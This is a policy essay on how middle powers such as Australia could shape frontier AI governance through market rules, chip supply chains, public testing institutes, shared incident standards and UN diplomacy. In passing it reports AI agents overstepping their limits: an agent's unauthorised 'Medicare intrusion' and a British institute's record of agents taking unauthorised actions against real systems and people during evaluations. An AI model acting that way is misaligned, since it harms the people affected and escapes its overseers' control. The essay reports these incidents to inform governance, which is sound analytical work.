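Albanese could not make a Chinese company test an open model, and he had little direct power over American developers. Speaking about the UN, he told *Insiders* that middle powers such as Australia needed "to exercise the influence that we have", according to The Queenslander's *Australia urges middle-power push for security council* (2026). He also argued in the interview that middle powers had a part in reducing the risks of AI.

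*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but still affects how AI is sold, used and regulated. Its government has to deal with models built elsewhere by companies it cannot license or tax.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, is the best-known sceptic of middle powers' influence. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his view, these countries never had more than marginal power to restrain frontier development through their own laws, and trying to do so is now counterproductive. He thinks they should govern how people use AI instead. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the race these countries can win is to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

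The Medicare intrusion shows a gap in this advice. The agent was an experimental model with no customers, so rules on use would not have covered it. But Leicht may still be right about what is achievable, because a government can lack the means to address a real danger.

### Conditions on access to a market

The European Union is in the strongest position to set conditions for selling AI models, such as an independent evaluation, because it has a very large market and a law on general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU, among those they examined, that legally required developers to have their models evaluated as of 30 July 2026. Australia could become one of the first countries to do so if Parliament passes the duties Albanese announced in November.

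A middle power's influence depends heavily on the size of its market. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year worldwide after the cost of serving its customers, and complying with a country's strict safety rule would cost it $1 billion a year, mostly through delayed releases. The developer would do better to leave that country if it earns less than $1 billion a year there. The table divides the developer's earnings among countries roughly in proportion to the size of their economies.

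| Who imposes the rule | Share of earnings | Earnings at stake | Company's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1.5% | $0.6 billion | Leave |
| Canada | 2% | $0.8 billion | Leave |
| Australia and Canada, with one rule | 3.5% | $1.4 billion | Comply |
| European Union | 17% | $6.8 billion | Comply |

A company's cost of complying hardly rises when a second country adopts the same rule, because the company does the work once. Australia and Canada could therefore get a company to comply with a shared rule even if neither could do so alone. If they instead wrote two different rules that each cost $1 billion to follow, the company would leave both countries.

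A rule that costs a company very little would keep it in Australia but might change nothing elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over this point. One argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and add risk assessments and disclosures only where the law requires them. European data-protection law had a wider effect because companies had to rebuild their data systems and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. The opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to the model itself, and customising a model for each market is expensive. Both arguments could be correct about different rules. An Australian evaluation would probably protect people abroad only if a bad result forced the developer to change the model.

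Governments also risk losing access to models they need, and the US government can cut off that access too. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls.

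### Chips and the machines that make them

Several middle powers supply things that American AI companies cannot easily replace. Brookings lists lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In principle, the Netherlands could withhold new machines, or the parts and servicing that existing ones need, until the AI companies accepted safety rules.

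This would be a poor way to restrain both the United States and China. Export controls already keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so new pressure would fall almost entirely on the United States. That would strengthen Trump's argument that caution helps China catch up. American rules also cover some foreign-made chip equipment that uses American technology, so Washington has a say over the same exports. Brookings advises against using these supplies as leverage because that would invite a confrontation.

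The suppliers could use their position more productively by helping to verify an agreement, since inspectors tracking chips would need to start at the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with only the United States and China on its governing council but anticipates that states with "specific leverage" over AI development may join. South Korea and the Netherlands would have a good claim to a seat.

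Australia's claim would be weaker because it mines critical minerals but makes neither advanced chips nor the machines that produce them. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, suggests becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain as one strategy. Australia might do this by providing land and electricity for data centres, but a company can choose another country before it builds. Australia's bargaining power would be greatest once an expensive centre was running, but changing the terms then would deter future investors.

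### Public testing institutes

A government that employs its own evaluators need not rely entirely on what companies disclose. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of agents that took unauthorised actions against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month. The institute's figures are evidence that the problem was not confined to one company's methods. They also mean that public evaluators need to contain the agents they test.

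The institutes' main weakness is that governments set up almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions without the legal power to act on its findings. An institute that relies on voluntary access also has to consider that a company embarrassed by one report can refuse access to its next model. Australia's AI Safety Institute has this problem too.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) makes a more optimistic case. It argues that AI systems will remain hard for outsiders to understand, which gives influence to whoever audits and certifies them. When the great powers cannot verify each other's claims, a technically capable middle power can act as a broker between them.

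The argument is sound but incomplete, because a broker needs the trust of both sides as well as technical skill. Chinese officials would have reason to suspect Australian inspectors of passing what they saw to the United States, since the two countries share intelligence. Singapore might be more acceptable. Australia could still contribute staff and methods to an inspectorate that another country led.

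### Shared standards

Governments can agree on how to test a model, what counts as a serious incident and how quickly a company must report one. Australia already belongs to an international network of public institutes that works on measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

Such standards can become stronger without a treaty. Insurers and large customers may start to require them, and a company that already meets a standard has less reason to oppose a law based on it. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect this "convergence through practice", but their data suggest it is far from complete. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 per cent of all provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose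 AI.

How a country defines a serious incident determines what companies must report there. If Australia counted any unauthorised access by an agent as serious while Canada counted only incidents that caused injury or major damage, OpenAI would have to report a case like the Medicare intrusion in Australia but not in Canada. Governments could agree on a common definition without the United States or China.

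Small groups will probably agree more easily than large ones. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers gain influence through partnerships built on complementary strengths. Britain's experience of testing and Australia's planned legal duties would fit together well. But a standard cannot stop a developer willing to ignore it, and it does little about models that companies never sell in the participating countries.

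### Convening and voting at the UN

Australia's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as China's, and Ireland used the Assembly to start the campaign that led to the nuclear treaty. Albanese made his fullest argument for this kind of influence on 21 September at the Partners for Multilateralism (P4M) summit in New York. The Queenslander reported that, in remarks released beforehand, he said middle powers "must accept their responsibility to play a stronger role", working through different partnerships. He listed AI among the world's problems and also used the speech to promote Australia's bid for the Security Council.

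Australia co-sponsored the summit's declaration with Barbados, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, India and Kenya. The Prime Minister of Canada published the text as *A joint commitment to multilateralism, international law, peace and prosperity* (2026). It mentions AI twice, once as an example of a technology that requires stronger cooperation and once in a list of subjects that need better coordination, along with finance, climate change and health. It does not mention testing, human control or the US-China race. The leaders' statement issued the same day was much more specific.

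Daniel Flitton, an Australian foreign affairs journalist, doubted that the new forum would achieve much. In the Lowy Institute's *P4M*, he wrote that such groups soon become occupied with hosting rights and communiqués, and that the UN already provides a place for debate. He also noted that Albanese was not among the four leaders who wrote a newspaper article to launch the initiative, but acknowledged that the organisers may not have asked Albanese.

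His criticism applies to a forum with no defined task. Governments could give P4M a task by using it to agree on incident reporting, but the declaration did not do so.

Convening may matter more after a disaster. Schwab and colleagues summarise another Chatham House argument, that effective global coordination will be feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only if it builds on existing institutions. The Medicare intrusion crossed a border but did too little damage to make such coordination feasible. If the argument is right, middle powers should prepare definitions and procedures now, because governments in an emergency are likely to use whatever is ready.

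### The social media ban as a precedent

Albanese's confidence came partly from Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Since December 2025, the law has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to block underage account holders. According to Global Issues, he told the General Assembly that more than 20 countries "are bringing in or have brought in" age restrictions.

The ban's early results were weak. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the ban and again three months after it began. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds reported encountering an age check, often one that relied only on a stated age or a photo. Between 15 and 19 per cent used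 a fake account. Daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

Another study, which Reuters reported in July, found a similar rate of continued use but also a fall in the share of children with accounts, from 52 to 42 per cent (Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026)). Both findings can be true because a child can watch videos without an account. The government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). The comparison is reasonable because a law that many teenagers evade can still change what parents and companies consider normal.

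In December, Meta said it had removed 1,536,000 under-16 accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the first year, while regulators said many teenagers were still on the platforms (The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026)). Meta's figure counts accounts, and one teenager can have several.

The ban is therefore better evidence that Australia can spread a policy than that the policy works. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had moved towards similar laws by the time the Newcastle team published its results in June. They were responding more to worried parents than to proof that such laws work. Governments could copy a policy on frontier AI in the same way, especially after a frightening incident.

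But imitation would achieve less with AI. Australia's age limit applies to children who live there, so the country benefits even if nobody else acts. A rule on training frontier models gives Australians little protection if the most dangerous model is in a laboratory elsewhere. Partial compliance is also less useful with AI. A ban that keeps only a fifth of children off a harmful service still benefits those children, but if four of five frontier developers contain their agents, the fifth can still cause a disaster.

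The United States and China also have more at stake in frontier AI than in Australian teenagers' social media accounts, because they regard AI as a source of military strength. An American company that wanted to accept Australia's terms on AI might therefore have to justify that decision to its own government.

### The campaign for a Security Council seat

Australia is seeking one of the ten non-permanent seats on the Security Council for 2029 and 2030. The General Assembly will vote in mid-2028. Two seats are available to the group of western countries that includes Australia, and by September only Australia and Finland had announced bids, AAP reported in The Queenslander. Even if it is unopposed, Australia needs two-thirds of the votes, or 129 if all 193 members take part. It last served in 2013 and 2014.

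A seat on the Security Council would give Australia some influence over AI. Procedural decisions need nine of the fifteen votes and cannot be vetoed, so Australia could help put an AI incident on the agenda over American or Chinese objections. It could not override a veto on other decisions. It would also chair the Council for a month once or twice during its term. That term could not begin before January 2029, far too late for the dangers that Amodei expected within a year.

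Albanese promoted the bid throughout the trip, beginning with the *Insiders* interview. The Queenslander reported that his pitch to UN members included the social media ban and Australia's work on AI risks, and later that he spent a significant portion of his General Assembly speech on the bid. He promised that Australia would amplify the voices of small states and middle powers. That promise appeals to the countries whose votes he needs, as does his call for the US and China to cooperate.

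The connection between AI and Australia's candidacy predates the interview. In September 2025, Foreign Minister Penny Wong called for standards on AI and promoted the existing candidacy in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate*. This suggests that AI was already campaign material, but it also shows that the government was asking for standards well before the Hugging Face incident made the subject popular.

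The campaign probably explains the appeal's prominence better than it explains Albanese's view. He had other reasons to speak, including Amodei's essay the week before and the coming Trump-Xi summit, and the vote was almost two years away. Norway helped start the leaders' statement and was not a candidate for the seat. But Finland was the other candidate, so its leadership on AI is open to the same suspicion as Australia's.

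Better evidence would come from the government's campaign plans, if it ever released them, and from what Albanese said about AI in private meetings with Trump. If he passes a strict law that annoys American investors, or keeps pressing the subject after mid-2028, the campaign will look like a minor motive, because a politician interested mainly in UN votes would have little reason to do either. Mixed motives would not make the appeal wrong, though they might make other governments less willing to follow Australia's lead.

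### The cost of disagreeing with Washington

The United States is Australia's main security partner, and Trump can punish an ally by imposing tariffs or by limiting defence cooperation or access to technology. So far there is no public sign that he has punished Australia for its position on AI. Trump and Albanese met briefly at Trump's gala dinner in New York after publicly taking opposite sides on AI, according to The Queenslander's *‘No longer fit for purpose’* (2026). The next day Albanese was due to tell the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the Indo-Pacific was "not a chessboard" for superpowers.

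Albanese had taken a similar risk before. In September 2025 he defended clean energy at the UN after Trump attacked climate policy there, RNZ (2025) reported. He also warned that the United States could not be relied on to uphold the international order alone, according to AAP's *Australia pitches social media age ban to world leaders*. Less than a month later, Trump received him at the White House and they signed an agreement on critical minerals. One friendly meeting does not prove that the disagreement did no harm, but it suggests that Trump will tolerate polite disagreement from an ally that has something he wants.

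Laws that affect American companies threaten Australia's relationship with the US more than speeches do. AAP News reported that the US government had called Australia's planned social media reforms censorship and said they would treat American companies unfairly. Albanese rejected the claim. An AI law with penalties for OpenAI or Google could easily draw the same complaint, and would affect an industry that Trump values more highly.

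Washington might also object to new institutions. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, had already dismissed the "hubbub" about middle-power coalitions, Flitton noted. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. Under the draft, members of Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing AI supply chains, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The apparent target, according to Brookings, was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not name China and its wording could cover other groups. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

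If the United States adopted that policy, allies might have to choose between American supply chains and an independent body that tested or inspected AI. Australia would lose much more by making that choice than by signing a non-binding statement. It would be more likely to avoid the choice if it joined with enough other suppliers and customers that the United States did not want to exclude them all.
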